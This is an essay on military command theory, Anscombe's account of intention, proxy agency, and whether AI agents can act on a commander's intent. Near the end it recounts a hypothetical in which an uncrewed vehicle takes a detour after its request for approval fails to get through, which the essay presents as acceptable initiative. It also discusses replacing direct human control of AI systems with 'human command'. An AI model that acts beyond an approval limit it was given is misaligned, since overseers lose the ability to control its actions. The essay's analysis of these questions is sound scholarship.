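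Software has become very good at sorting information since van Creveld wrote in 1985, so it may well relieve the overload. It can do less about the enemy's unpredictability, because no sensor can find out where the enemy will send its trucks if the enemy hasn't yet decided. Peter Roberts, in Wavell Room's *Command and Control* (2023), applies van Creveld's thesis to courses of action generated by AI. He accepts using data to settle some of a commander's questions, but he thinks an unpredictable adversary makes certainty on any battlefield "a fleeting moment at best", and he warns against putting off decisions until the information is complete.

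Sorting also has a drawback that the Marines identified early. People who see something for themselves have a sense of how far to trust it. *Command and Control Theory* points out that they usually lose this sense when the information comes second-hand, and that the danger is worse when an impressive display makes the information look reliable. An officer watching the building from across the street would know that the dust was thick and the trucks half hidden, but the screen reduces all of that to a figure of 87 per cent.

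The manual offers an old remedy, the directed telescope, which is a trusted subordinate or a sensor that a commander points at one thing and that reports straight back. The officer could ask a patrol to report what the men were loading, and so get at least one fact that the software hadn't selected. Commanders who overuse the technique can damage their subordinates' trust, as the generals in the helicopters presumably did.

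### Pigeau and McCann on creative will

Pigeau and McCann began studying command and control for a Canadian defence institute in 1993, and after a year of reading and interviews they decided to start from scratch. NATO's definitions of the two terms were circular, because each relied on the other. Pairing the terms was also fairly new. A historian pointed out to them that General Slim had lectured American staff officers on higher command in 1952 without using the word "control".

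They first define control as the structures and processes that command devises to enable itself and to manage risk. Control covers nearly everything an army can write down or build, including rules of engagement, databases, weapons, plans and even the chain of command. Structures narrow a problem to a manageable size, and processes get work done within those limits. Every procedure an army adopts also reduces its flexibility, because it rules out others that might have suited the situation better.

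Someone has to invent these structures and change them when they stop fitting. This is the job of command, which Pigeau and McCann define as "the creative expression of human will necessary to accomplish the mission". By will they mean "diligent purposefulness", which requires both motivation and opportunity. They illustrate motivation with working to rule. Workers who do only what the rules require can nearly halt a factory, because it depends on them to solve many small problems that no rule covers. They still have the creativity to solve these problems but are no longer motivated to use it.

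Their smallest example is a soldier with a rifle. Deciding when to pull the trigger is command, because the soldier has to judge whether the conditions are right and it is safe to fire, and whether to accept responsibility for hitting or missing. Firing again at the same target, while watching where the shots land and correcting the aim, is control. If someone else tells the soldier exactly when to shoot and when to stop, that person is commanding and the soldier is only controlling.

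This account implies that giving an order is not always an act of command. If a platoon commander receives an order from a company commander and passes it to a sergeant unchanged, the platoon commander has exercised control but not command. To command, the platoon commander would have had to interpret the order and alter it to suit the situation. The account also implies that someone with nobody to give orders to, such as a pilot alone in a fighter or a soldier cut off from the rest of the unit, can still command.

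Pigeau and McCann define a commander as the person who came up with an idea, rather than the person with the authority to give the order. They see rank as a way of giving certain people the opportunity to command, but by their definition any private might command.

If we apply the definition to the operations room, it seems that nobody commanded the strike, even though an aircraft destroyed a building on orders. The officer passed the software's proposal to the aircrew unchanged, much as the platoon commander passed on the order. The software can't have commanded the strike either, because the definition mentions only human will.

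The rule about relayed orders is too strict, though. A general who spends all night testing the staff's plan and then approves it unchanged has surely commanded. The rifle example is a better guide. The soldier's first shot needs no new idea, but it counts as command because the soldier asks whether the shot is right and is ready to answer for it. So an officer who approves a proposal word for word is commanding if their own judgement decided the matter, and only relaying it if they never asked whether it was right.

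### Do only humans command?

Pigeau and McCann say that their whole position rests on the premise that "only humans command". They introduce it as an assumption and later call it an axiom, and they remark that their definition embodies it. To that extent, the premise is a stipulation. If we defined cooking as the human preparation of food, no machine could cook, even if it made the same meals as a person. Similarly, defining command as human means that a machine can't be called a commander, but it doesn't show that a machine can't do a commander's work.

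But they also give reasons. They say only humans can think flexibly enough to solve unexpected problems, accept responsibility for success or failure, and have the drive to turn a satisfactory performance into an outstanding one. These are separate claims about creativity, responsibility and will, and some hold up better today than others.

The claim about creativity is the most doubtful. Pigeau and McCann cite a standard definition in which a creative process is original, addresses a problem, and carries the idea through to completion. They insist that creativity is an everyday ability, and one of their examples is planning another way home from work, which a phone can now do. At the other extreme, by late 2026 AI systems had proved famous mathematical conjectures that specialists had failed to prove for decades. Such a proof meets all three conditions of the definition.

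These mathematical results show that creativity isn't reserved for humans, so anyone who still thinks military creativity is needs a reason specific to war. The results don't show that AI would make a good general. A computer can check a proof, but a commander faces an enemy who lies, and the commander may never learn whether another plan would have worked better. Pigeau and McCann mention that later theories of creativity also require intention and a sense of personal identity. Adding those requirements would protect the claim that creativity is reserved for humans, but only by turning it into a claim about will.

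The Marines' manual has a similar weakness. It calls judgement "a purely human skill", beyond any artificial intelligence of the time, because nobody can reduce it to rules. That was a fair point about expert systems, which followed rules that programmers wrote out. Today's AI systems learn mostly from examples, so a machine might learn to judge a situation even if nobody can write down the rules. It might still judge badly, and we would have to test it to find out.

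Will is harder to assess because Pigeau and McCann include in it both reaching one's own decision and being determined to act on it despite opposition. An AI agent that works at a task for hours, trying another route whenever one fails, has something like that determination. It is much less clear whether it reaches decisions of its own. People chose the conjectures and wanted the proofs. Likewise, the officer already wanted to keep weapons from reaching the front before the shift began, while the software ranked buildings because somebody had set it to.

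Improvements in performance don't directly affect responsibility. Pigeau and McCann measure a person's capacity for command by competency, authority and responsibility, and they want the three to rise together. They define responsibility as a willingness to answer for how one uses one's authority and a sense of obligation to the mission. They call it dangerous command when people have authority but won't accept responsibility for it, and ineffectual command when people accept responsibility without having enough authority. Their example of ineffectual command is General Roméo Dallaire, who led the UN force in Rwanda.

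Pigeau and McCann then apply the scheme to automation, which may be the most useful part of the paper. An automated system with the power to act is a case of dangerous command, because it has authority but can't accept responsibility. The human commander must still answer for the system but has lost some authority to it, and so may move into ineffectual command. Pigeau and McCann were thinking of machines that fire by themselves, but an officer with four minutes is in much the same position, with full formal authority and little chance to use it.

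They assert without argument that machines can't accept responsibility. This is the most plausible of their three claims, but it supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. If it is right, armies have good reason not to give machines command, but machines might still be able to do the thinking that commanders have done. An officer can accept responsibility for a strike even when software has done all the thinking behind it. Clausewitz's two qualities can be separated in the same way. A machine might one day have the coup d'oeil, but someone else would still need the courage to answer for acting on it.

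### King on command as a team's work

King thinks it is out of date to picture command as individuals making up their own minds, like Clausewitz's general or the soldier with the rifle. In King's account, the mission command of the Second World War suited commanders who were often out of radio contact and whose decisions affected only their own troops in small actions, so they could follow their instincts without causing chaos. Today even fairly junior commanders combine ground, air and sea forces and must also consider information and civilians, so an instinctive decision can upset several other people's plans.

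King concludes that command has become collective. The commander, deputies and staff share the work of deciding and prepare for it together. He describes a method called decision point tactics, in which the staff anticipate likely choices and work through them before the operation starts. Commanders still use initiative, but within possibilities the team has already rehearsed. King says intuition now depends on collective preparation rather than "individual instinct on the spot".

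If he is right, the officer didn't need to find the building or study all the video personally, as long as someone on the team made the judgement. The day before, the staff might have asked how a weapons store would look different from a bakery on a drone's camera, and agreed that nobody should approve a strike on such a building without seeing what went into the trucks. Four minutes might then be enough, because the officer would only have to check what was loaded.

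Software could join a team like this as another source of proposals for the others to criticise. But a deputy who recommends a strike can be questioned about it, and expects to be. The team also has to think of the right question beforehand. Rehearsal works for situations that people foresee, but much of what Clausewitz called friction comes from chance events that they don't. If nobody thought of flour, the officer has only two still images to judge from as the trucks pull away.

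## Whose intention is carried out when an order is obeyed?

Teams can't rehearse everything, so mission command relies on the commander's intent to guide subordinates when something unexpected happens. The intent is a short statement of the operation's purpose and the end state the commander wants. Suppose a colonel orders a captain to take a bridge by dawn so that a relief column can cross the river and reach a besieged town. When the captain's company arrives at four in the morning, the bridge is down and the radio has failed, but there is an open ford two kilometres upstream. The captain takes the ford and sends a guide to the column, which crosses at dawn.

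Most officers would say that the captain carried out the colonel's intention, even though the colonel meant the captain to take a bridge and had never heard of the ford. To explain how the captain could carry out the colonel's intention by doing something the colonel never thought of, we need a closer account of what people intend when they act.

### Anscombe on the question "Why?"

Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. If you knock a cup off the table and say something startled you, you have given a cause, not a reason. The question still applies if you answer "for no particular reason", because that answer accepts that you might have had one. It doesn't apply if you acted involuntarily, or if you didn't know your action fitted the description in the question, as with the officer who approves a strike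 on a weapons store and unknowingly destroys a bakery.

In Anscombe's main example, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump, which fills the cistern that supplies a house. Someone has put a slow poison in the source, so he is also poisoning the people who live there. If he knows this and wants them dead, each answer to the question "Why?" gives a further description of what he is doing. He moves his arm to pump, pumps to fill the cistern, and fills the cistern to kill them. These all describe one action, and each description gives his intention in doing what the previous one describes.

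The man might know about the poison but say he didn't care and was only doing his job. Anscombe held that this isn't the kind of answer that marks an intentional action, so the poisoning doesn't belong in the series. She then asked whether people can settle what they intend just by saying so.

The captain's actions form a similar series: leading the company along the river, attacking the guards, taking the bridge, opening a way for the column and relieving the town. A captain who was only doing the job might treat taking the bridge as the final aim. If the bridge were in ruins, that captain would still seize it, post sentries and report success at dawn, even though the column could not cross.

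Anscombe also stated that you can't be doing one thing in order to achieve another if you accept that it won't achieve it. If a sergeant tells the captain that the column won't get across even if the company takes the bridge, and the captain agrees but attacks anyway, the captain must have some other purpose. The words "so that a relief column can cross" therefore explain the colonel's order and also imply when the captain should stop trying to take the bridge.

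### The director who cannot see

People can usually say what they are doing without looking. On a night march, the captain can say "we're going to the bridge", while an enemy scout would have to work it out from the company's direction. Anscombe called the captain's knowledge "practical knowledge" and compared it to a shopping list. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists have butter on them but the man comes home with margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping and the detective has made one in his list.

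But to know that you are opening a window, you must know that the window is opening, which anyone can find out by looking. Anscombe asked how there could be two such different ways of knowing exactly the same thing. She rejected the answer that you know only what you are *trying* to do and must look to find out what is happening, because it separates what people do from what happens, whereas she held that "I do what happens".

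In section 45, Anscombe returned to the puzzle with another example. A man directs a project, such as putting up a building, purely by giving orders, without seeing it or getting any reports. His imagination, which would have to be superhuman, takes the place of his eyesight. Someone idly wondering how to build a house can leave many points open, but this man has to settle everything in the right sequence. Anscombe called his knowledge of what is done practical knowledge.

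Özaltun (2016), in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, treats Anscombe's example as a definition of an agent. The workmen carry the doors and pillars, but the director is the agent who builds the house because he decides what happens next at each step. If he talked about the roof, then the doors, then the foundations, nobody could build a house by obeying him, even if everything he said were true. On this reading, Anscombe took away the director's eyesight and his physical part in the work to show that neither makes someone an agent, though in real life nobody could act without them.

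By this standard, the officer in the operations room was nearly the director's opposite, with pictures of the building but almost nothing left to decide. The colonel is between the two, having decided the purpose, place and deadline and left the rest to the captain.

### Does the director know anything if nobody obeys?

The obvious objection is that the director can't know what the house is like, only what it is like if the workmen have obeyed him. Anscombe replied that this would make him like someone who says that things are as he imagines them if what he imagines is true. She had once written "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut, and she asked whether she should have said "this is what I am writing, if my intention is getting executed" or simply "this is what I am writing".

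Still, the chalk might have failed, and workmen do disobey. Section 45 says the writer's knowledge would have been the same even then, but philosophers disagree about whether Anscombe meant this. Özaltun attributes the claim to an imaginary opponent, partly because the next lines make fun of a "funny sort of knowledge" whose object isn't the case. On this reading, practical knowledge depends on success. If nothing appears on the board, the writer did not know what she was writing, because she had failed to write anything, even though she hadn't misjudged any evidence.

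Other readers require less knowledge than Özaltun does. Donald Davidson denied that acting intentionally requires knowledge. In his example, someone pressing hard on a pen to make ten carbon copies may doubt that all ten are coming out, but if all ten do come out, the person made them intentionally. Richard Moran limits what agents know without observation to the description under which they act intentionally. John McDowell is closer to Özaltun, and insists that what agents say they are doing expresses knowledge only if it is true in the ordinary way.

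Michael Thompson holds that practical knowledge is about something still in progress. Hubbs (2016), in *Anscombe on Intentions and Commands*, illustrates Thompson's view with a man who is pumping water into a cistern when a hydrogen bomb goes off. The man never fills the cistern, but he *was* filling it and knew that he was. Adrian Haddock adds that people can still be doing something while they deal with a setback. For example, a writer whose chalk gives out is still writing the sentence while picking up another piece.

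Suppose that just before dawn the colonel tells a staff officer, "We're taking the bridge." This is false, and Özaltun seems right that the colonel doesn't know it in any sense. A commander who assumed an order had been carried out because it had been given would send the column to a ruined bridge. But "We're getting the column across" would be true, because the captain has moved on to the ford, much as the writer picked up new chalk. It is less certain that the colonel *knows* this without a report. It is true only because the captain understood what the bridge was for, so the colonel would at least need good reason to trust the captain to understand that.

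Hubbs considers a harder case, in which the workmen respond to the director's first order by going on strike. Perhaps nobody is then building a house in any sense, in which case the director doesn't know that one is being built. Hubbs thinks this can't happen to someone acting alone, because forming an intention is already the first step towards carrying it out, whereas with an order somebody else has to take that step.

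### Orders and intentions

Anscombe compared orders and intentions throughout the book. She said an order describes a future action, addresses the person who is to do it, and has a form meant to get them to do it. We justify both orders and intentions by showing what good they would bring about, not by giving evidence that they will succeed. The colonel could reasonably order the captain to take the bridge while thinking the company would probably fail.

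Orders and statements of intention are also alike in how other people can contradict them. If an army doctor tells a soldier to clench his teeth, and the soldier has false teeth and hands them over, the order can't be carried out, but nobody has contradicted it. Someone would contradict it by saying "Do not clench your teeth". Similarly, if the man at the pump says "I'm replenishing the water supply", telling him that there is a hole in the pipe only informs him that he won't succeed. To contradict him, someone has to say "Oh, no, you aren't" and start breaking the pipe with a pickaxe.

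If a flood carried the bridge away, the order to take it would lapse without anyone contradicting it. But enemy engineers who blew it up to keep the column out would contradict the colonel's intention, as the person with the pickaxe would. They could do so without knowing about the order, as long as they knew that someone meant to bring troops across.

But Anscombe thought the comparison failed on a central point, because agents know what they are doing and "an order is not a piece of knowledge". Hubbs finds another difference in disobedience. A captain who accepts an order to take a bridge forms an intention and may fail to carry it out, whereas a captain who refuses never forms the intention and so hasn't failed at anything they were trying to do. Both are failures for the colonel, who wanted the bridge. People can't disobey their own intentions in this way, because rejecting the aim means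 giving up the intention. Hubbs uses this to explain why Anscombe mocked Kant's idea of making laws for oneself, which she compared to calling every decision a vote that one wins 1–0.

Anscombe borrowed a remark from Theophrastus, Aristotle's pupil, to describe cases where someone does try but fails: "the mistake is in the performance, not in the judgment". If a person says "Now I press Button A" and presses Button B, we correct what they did, not what they said. In Özaltun's example, someone says they will visit a friend and gets lost on the way. We tell them they should have printed a map rather than accuse them of lying.

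A captain who gets lost in the dark and captures the wrong bridge has made a mistake in performance. The colonel may have made a mistake in judgement by relying on a week-old photograph in which the intended bridge was still standing. Correcting the captain's mistake means marching to the intended bridge, but correcting the colonel's means changing the order. With the radio out, only the captain can change it, although the colonel gave it.

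### Plans that somebody else fills in

The captain needs to change part of the order and keep the rest, which is easier to understand if intentions have parts. Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention is usually part of a larger plan, and that plans are partial, with details left for later. Someone may decide in January to spend August in Scotland and not think about trains until June. Much of the effort of working out every detail in January would be wasted if the timetable changed.

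A person with a partial plan must still choose means in time to carry it out, avoid commitments that clash with it, and not reopen the question without good reason. Roth (2004), in *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments*, illustrates the requirement about means with two people who intend to go to Las Vegas by car, only one of whom can drive. If the one who can drive says "we're going" but refuses to drive, they are irrational, even though they might sensibly have had mixed feelings about the trip.

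The colonel's plan was partial in the same way. It had an end (getting the column across), a means (the bridge) and a deadline, and it left the route and the attack to the captain. When the bridge was down, the plan needed another means, and the ford was available. But the new means also has to fit the rest of the plan. If the colonel has told the artillery to shell the upstream bank at first light, the ford is a terrible choice, and a captain who knows only about the bridge can't know that.

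Bratman's theory began with individuals, who fill in their own plans. In his later work on acting together, each participant intends that the group do something, and each intends that their detailed plans fit with the others'. On this approach, the colonel and the captain would have two matching intentions, and the captain would act on the captain's own intention after taking the colonel's wishes into account.

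### Acting directly on another person's intention

Roth thinks this leaves something out. When you act today on a decision you made yesterday, you don't normally decide again. If you had to, yesterday's decision wouldn't have settled anything. Roth argues that one person's decision can similarly settle what another will do. On his view, if Lisa tells you to go to the store, you may act directly on her intention without "re-issuing" it, his term for weighing the case for going and forming your own intention to replace hers.

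You can carry out another person's intention without anything mysterious passing between you. They must communicate the intention, and you must come to intend the action too, in the sense that you keep to their decision and carry it out. They must also have the authority to settle the matter, and you must be entitled to rely on their conclusion, as you normally rely on your own past decisions without reviewing the reasons. If Lisa decided that you should go to the store and someone asks why you are going, you may soon run out of answers and have to refer them to her.

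Consent is one possible source of this authority, but you can follow an order without first agreeing to take orders, as when a stranger at the scene of an accident tells you to call an ambulance. Roth suggests that this kind of authority may come with being social creatures, much as authority over our own future actions comes with being creatures who plan. It always has limits, and you should think again if an instruction is crazy.

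Story (2020), in *Essays Concerning the Social Dimensions of Human Agency*, applies the idea to instructions in general. In Story's example, a colleague phones to ask someone in the office for a document and tells them to try the filing cabinet, then the bookshelf, then the desk, where it turns up. The person in the office did all the searching but made hardly any of the decisions, and Story concludes that the search expressed both people's agency. Story notes that most philosophers treat instructions as ways of giving people reasons and miss this.

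The captain decided much more than the person in the office, but only about how to get the column across. The colonel had already settled whether it should cross, and the captain did not reopen that question. So on Roth's view, the captain acted directly on the colonel's intention that the column should cross, and formed a new intention to take the ford. If the captain had stopped at the ruined bridge to consider whether the town was worth relieving, they would have been re-issuing the colonel's intention, even if they ended up agreeing with it.

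Someone who thinks that orders only give reasons can describe the same night differently. The order gave the captain a reason to take the bridge and a further reason to get the column across, and only the second was still any use. The captain heads for the ford under both descriptions, so the example doesn't show which is right. But Roth's better explains what the captain owes the colonel. When Jack and Sue are walking together and Jack goes too fast, Sue can complain in a way that a passer-by can't, and Roth traces this to the intention they are acting on. Likewise, a captain who gave up at the bridge would have let down the colonel in particular, as well as failing the town.

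Roth also argues that if you are in charge of a day out and the museum is too crowded, your authority often extends to choosing a reasonable alternative, even though your companion agreed only to the museum. Similarly, the colonel could have sent the captain to the ford instead if the radio had worked. But the captain had to revise the plan alone, whereas in Roth's example the person in charge revises it.

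### Acting through a proxy

Armies get round this by authorising subordinates to decide. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, explains how one person's act can count as the act of another person or a group. When a company's lawyers file the papers, the company files for bankruptcy. When a spokesperson reads out a statement, the group has announced something. Several conditions have to hold:

- The person or group represented has authorised the proxy.
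- The proxy acts within the limits of the authorisation.
- The proxy accepts the role and acts in it.
- The people on the other side of the dealings recognise the proxy as acting in that role.

A proxy can have a lot of freedom. If you give someone power of attorney to manage your investments, you count as buying and selling whatever they buy and sell. You are intentionally managing your investments through them, but you don't intentionally buy any particular share, and you may not know that they bought it. Proxies can also authorise further proxies, so an organisation can act through a long chain of people.

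This fits the ford case well. The colonel intentionally got the column across, through the captain, but did not intentionally take the ford. The captain intended both. As with Anscombe's man at the pump, one operation has several descriptions, but here different people intend it under different descriptions.

The condition about recognition applies to the captain's message telling the column to change its route, although the enemy can lose a ford without recognising the captain's role. Ludwig is mainly interested in acts such as announcing and signing, which work only because other people accept them, and the captain's message is an act of this kind. The column's commander had orders to cross at the bridge. If that officer hadn't accepted that the captain could speak for the colonel, the company would have held the ford while the column waited downstream.

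Ludwig thinks that people who join an organisation accept its structure, even if they don't know the details, much as people accept contracts without reading the small print. He leaves aside people who are forced to join. Many armies rely on conscripts, so his account would have to be extended to cover all soldiers.

Giving an order is also different from authorising a proxy. *Proxy Responsibility* argues that if I order Brian to kill Scott, I haven't killed Scott by proxy, because I had no power to authorise a crime. Likewise, if the colonel ordered a captain to murder prisoners to keep the crossing secret, the captain would not be acting as the colonel's proxy, though the colonel might still be responsible in other ways.

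### Common intent

Authorisation lets the captain choose the ford but doesn't help the captain choose well. Pigeau and McCann, who held that any soldier can command, saw that an army would soon be in chaos if all its members used their creativity without restraint, while too much control would leave them unmotivated. Their answer was common intent, which Stewart (2006) summarises in *Mission command* as the explicit intent the commander states plus any implicit intent relevant to the operation. Implicit intent is what people already share without saying it. It comes from shared knowledge, similar reasoning ability, and shared commitment and motivation.

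The colonel named the bridge, the deadline and the column, but probably didn't say that the column had heavy lorries, that the captain should not lose half the company to save ten minutes, or that a wrecked bridge was no use. A captain who had trained with the colonel for a year would know all this, but one who had arrived the day before might not.

Stewart compares implicit intent to a reserve that a force can draw on when communication fails. A force used to mission command has a large reserve, and can still centralise for a while if it needs to. A force used to detailed orders is cheaper and quicker to train, but has little to fall back on when orders stop coming. The argument is theoretical, and such a reserve would be hard to measure. But it explains why an army can't switch to mission command when its radios fail, since trust and experience take years to build.

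Commanders can also say more. Colonel Christian Rousseau, in a chapter of *The Operational Art*, edited by English (2006), argues that the main reason for telling subordinates why they are doing something is to help them improvise. He recommends a list by the psychologist Gary Klein of seven things to tell them. The colonel might have filled it in like this:

- Purpose: the column must reach the town.
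- Objective, as a picture of the outcome: at dawn the lorries are driving across the bridge.
- Steps: seize the near end, clear the far bank, then signal the column.
- Rationale: it is the only crossing we know of that will carry lorries.
- Decisions that may come up: whether to wait for engineers if the bridge has been damaged.
- Outcomes to avoid: drawing the enemy's reserves towards the column.
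- Constraints: keep off the upstream bank after first light, when the artillery will be firing.

The steps are useless once the bridge is down. The rationale helps much more, because the captain knows from it to check that the riverbed will bear a lorry. If the colonel had chosen the bridge because the enemy had left it unguarded, the captain would need to check the ford for guards instead. The constraint might rule out the ford, or require the column to cross before daylight. Rousseau, in English's collection, says that orders include most of this information, but that headquarters normally keep some of it in their own planning documents.

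Some officers doubt that written statements of intent do much good. *Short Bursts*, an article in the *Canadian Army Journal*, calls the current practice fundamentally flawed and says that Canadian and Allied doctrine had no precedent for it before the 1990s. Notable commanders in the major battles of the twentieth century never wrote such statements. This is a problem for the view that mission command depends on them, but not for the theory of common intent, which allows for commanders who write little because their subordinates already share so much with them.

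### When taking the ford counts

To carry out the colonel's intention, the captain must take the ford *because* it will get the column across. The column's crossing isn't enough to show that the captain did so. Suppose the captain took the ford only to get the company out of the wind, and the column found it by chance. The colonel would get the desired result, but nobody would have brought it about for the colonel's reason. The case would be like that of Özaltun's bystander, whose imaginings happen to come true.

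To judge whether the column can cross at the ford, the captain, or a machine in the captain's place, also needs to know what is in the column, because infantry can wade through water that would stop a lorry. The colonel may also have meant to bring the wounded back over the bridge at noon, when the river will be too high to ford. In that case, taking the ford carries out only part of the intention, and the captain should get the column across and also start looking for engineers.

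It is harder to say how far up the series of reasons the captain may go. The colonel wanted the bridge for the column and the column for the town. Suppose the captain learns from refugees that the town surrendered at midnight. Getting the column across now serves no purpose that the colonel mentioned, and might lead it into a trap. The captain could turn the column back and claim to be following the colonel's intention more faithfully than by waving it through. But the refugees may be wrong, and the colonel may have other uses for troops on the far bank. The captain has good reason to hold the ford, stop the column short of it and send a runner to the colonel. Changing the means required the captain to know about rivers and lorries, but cancelling the crossing would require knowing what else the colonel wanted, and the further up the series the captain goes, the less the captain can learn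 about that from the order.

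## Can a machine act on a commander's intent?

Suppose the colonel sends a dozen uncrewed vehicles to the river instead of the captain's company, with one AI agent directing them under the same order. They reach the same ruined bridge with the radio dead. The agent finds the ford, drives its heaviest vehicle across to test the riverbed, and sends a small drone back to guide the column, which crosses at dawn. The colonel gets the result the captain would have delivered, so it isn't obvious whether anything is missing.

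Davidovic (2026) explains in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that designers of older systems had to program every goal in advance. A system could raise an alarm when something crossed a perimeter, but a commander couldn't tell it halfway through an operation to start looking for a hostage. Agents built on large language models take such instructions in ordinary words. In Davidovic's example, a commander says that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage, and the agent picks out the most likely truck because three cameras caught a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothes.

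*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) treats the higher commander's intent as text that software can extract from the written order. It includes the intent of the commanders one and two levels up, and *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models plan operations, also calls for both. The second level would help at the river. The colonel's order explained only that the column had to reach the town, but the general's might explain why the town mattered, and therefore what to do if it had surrendered. The planning design still relies on the commander's judgement to identify tasks that the intent requires but nobody wrote down, such as finding a ford.

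### Tool, proxy or agent

On the simplest view, the machine is a tool, and the colonel took the ford with it as a cook cuts bread with a knife. The act was then clearly the colonel's. But a knife doesn't choose where to cut. The machine chose the ford, and the colonel couldn't have explained why until the machine's log arrived.

*Conceptualizing Agency*, by Zhang and Varshney, illustrates the same difficulty with the example of a man who uses AI to help him draw a robot. When someone asks why he shaded the arm a certain way, he can only say that the AI did it. Zhang and Varshney use Anscombe's account of practical knowledge to argue that he has lost some of his agency. He would have lost less with a human helper, because he could have referred the question to that person. They take this idea from the philosopher Ben Laurence, who calls it epistemic deferment. A sailor hauling a rope in a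 storm may not know the plan, but can refer anyone who asks to the ship's captain, who does. Zhang and Varshney hold that only a conscious being who can give and take reasons can fill the captain's role. An AI system is an artefact, so on their view a person cannot defer to it in this way.

This argument works better against machines as captains than against machines as sailors. In the river example, the colonel knows the purpose, and that purpose explains everything the vehicles did. Only the choice of ford needs a further explanation, and "the riverbed will bear a lorry" is a good one, whether it comes from a log or a lieutenant. Zhang and Varshney would call the log a simulation of giving reasons, but this relies on their premise that reasons require consciousness, which other philosophers dispute.

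If the machine isn't just a tool, it might be the colonel's proxy. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes a mandate as a record of what an agent may do for someone, including its goals, scope, duration, constraints and tolerance for risk. The person represented creates the mandate by authorising it and can revoke it. On this account, even a thermostat's temperature setting is a minimal mandate, so there is no sharp line between using a device and delegating to it. The colonel's order could easily contain all the elements of a mandate. But Ludwig's conditions also require a proxy to accept the role and act in it, which only something that can act intentionally can do.

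The law could get round this by treating the machine's acts as the colonel's. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reviews attempts to apply the law of agency to AI agents. Under that law, people who act on instructions bind the person they act for and owe that person loyalty. Kolt, a legal scholar it discusses, finds that AI agents fit badly because it is hard to establish what they know and how much discretion they have been given. A legal rule might still settle who pays for the damage, but it wouldn't show that the machine had carried out the colonel's intention, since the same rule would cover a machine that entered the ford by accident.

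The proxy view therefore depends on whether a machine can act intentionally, which may be a matter of degree. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* measures agency along five dimensions, so one system can have more of one kind of agency and less of another.

- Goal-directedness: it helps to predict what the system will do if we ascribe goals to it, as with a chess program that is after your queen. Bacteria pass this test and pocket calculators don't.
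- Autonomy: the system starts acting without a prompt from someone else. It has more autonomy if its behaviour comes from learning and not from what its designer built in.
- Efficacy: the system affects the world without a person in between.
- Planning: the system has learned that some things are worth having for what they lead to, and can act on this over long periods.
- Intentionality: the system acts for reasons. Dung thinks it is enough for this that a system has beliefs and can examine its reasons, then endorse or reject them. Dung leaves open whether anything simpler would do, and whether such a system would have to be conscious.

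The software in the operations room has almost no efficacy on this scale, because it only shows proposals to an officer who then acts. But its output may determine which building the aircraft destroys. Efficacy is therefore a poor guide to questions about command, because it measures who physically acts rather than whose judgement determines the action. Dung's remarks about language models are also out of date. Dung describes ChatGPT as inactive until someone prompts it, but agents built on such models now work for many hours after a single instruction.

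Within goal-directedness, the account distinguishes habitual from goal-directed control, and this distinction is its most useful part for the bridge example. A creature with habitual control has learned which actions tend to be rewarded, while one with goal-directed control represents the outcome it seeks and chooses actions for their effect on it. Psychologists separate the two in animals by making the outcome worthless. After food has made a rat ill, the rat will keep pressing the lever that delivers it if the pressing is a habit, but will stop if it was pressing to get the food. The ruined bridge tests a machine in the same way. A machine that had learned to capture bridges would still capture this one, but a machine that represented the goal of getting the column across would look for another crossing.

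So if the machine at the river works as the story suggests, it is an agent to a considerable degree. "Agent" seems a better description than "tool" or "proxy", and it lets people investigate the remaining doubt, which is whether the machine took the ford *because* the column could cross there.

### Human command and shared control

In April 2026, Hepworth and colleagues proposed treating machines as subordinates under mission command. They want "meaningful human command" to replace the more familiar demand for "meaningful human control", which they take to mean that a person directly supervises a system and can step in. Such supervision needs a radio link that an enemy can jam, and it gives up much of the speed that armies want from the machines. Under their proposal, a human commander still sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, but shares control with the machine, which works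 out how to do the job and adjusts as it goes.

They illustrate this with an invented story much like the one about the bridge. A soldier is badly wounded, helicopters can't get through, and the commander tells an uncrewed ground vehicle to take the soldier to surgery. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks a partly covered one. The commander orders it to put concealment before speed, and to send a message and a recommendation if any deviation would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. The track is dusty, so the vehicle slows down, which adds 2 or 3 per cent and needs no permission. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the only suitable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle requests approval, but the message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander's approval arrives when it is already partway round.

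They use this story to give new ratings to six principles of mission command, which R. J. Bunker assessed in 2020 for the Association of the United States Army.

| Principle | Can machines meet it? Bunker, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 | Reason for the 2026 rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No | A commander can have confidence in a machine, but the machine can't trust the commander |
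| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, in a functional sense | The machine can hold a working model of the mission, its limits and the intent |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes | The intent supplies goals and limits for the machine's choices |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes | Orders state the result and leave out the method |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within bounds | The vehicle worked out a detour that nobody had programmed |
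| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes | Machines can measure risks and compare them |

The upgrades have little evidence behind them, since the vehicle in the story understands the order only because it was written that way. Hepworth and colleagues admit, when discussing future research, that studies of shared understanding between people and machines have measured only the human side, mostly with questionnaires, and that the machine's understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined". Their "yes" for shared understanding is better read as a specification for engineers to meet.

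The rating for risk acceptance also looks wrong. The vehicle calculated the chance that the enemy would detect it on each route, but the commander accepted that risk on behalf of an unconscious, wounded soldier. Accepting it requires what Clausewitz called courage in the face of responsibility, which skill at calculation doesn't provide.

The missing trust may matter less than the table implies. Armies want subordinates to trust their commanders partly so that they will use their initiative without fearing blame if it goes badly, and a machine doesn't fear blame. The commander's confidence in the machine still matters, but people can easily base it on the wrong thing. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that always stays close to the platoon sergeant. The soldiers might think it had grown fond of the sergeant, when a quirk in its training had made it favour a familiar beacon.

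Davidovic draws the opposite conclusion from the same abilities. Agents that interpret a commander's words, set their own sub-goals and decide when to ask for help are taking over the parts of the work where humans were supposed to exercise judgement. Davidovic therefore argues that armies cannot justifiably use some of these agents, especially those that combine battlefield data or manage a battle where lives are at stake.

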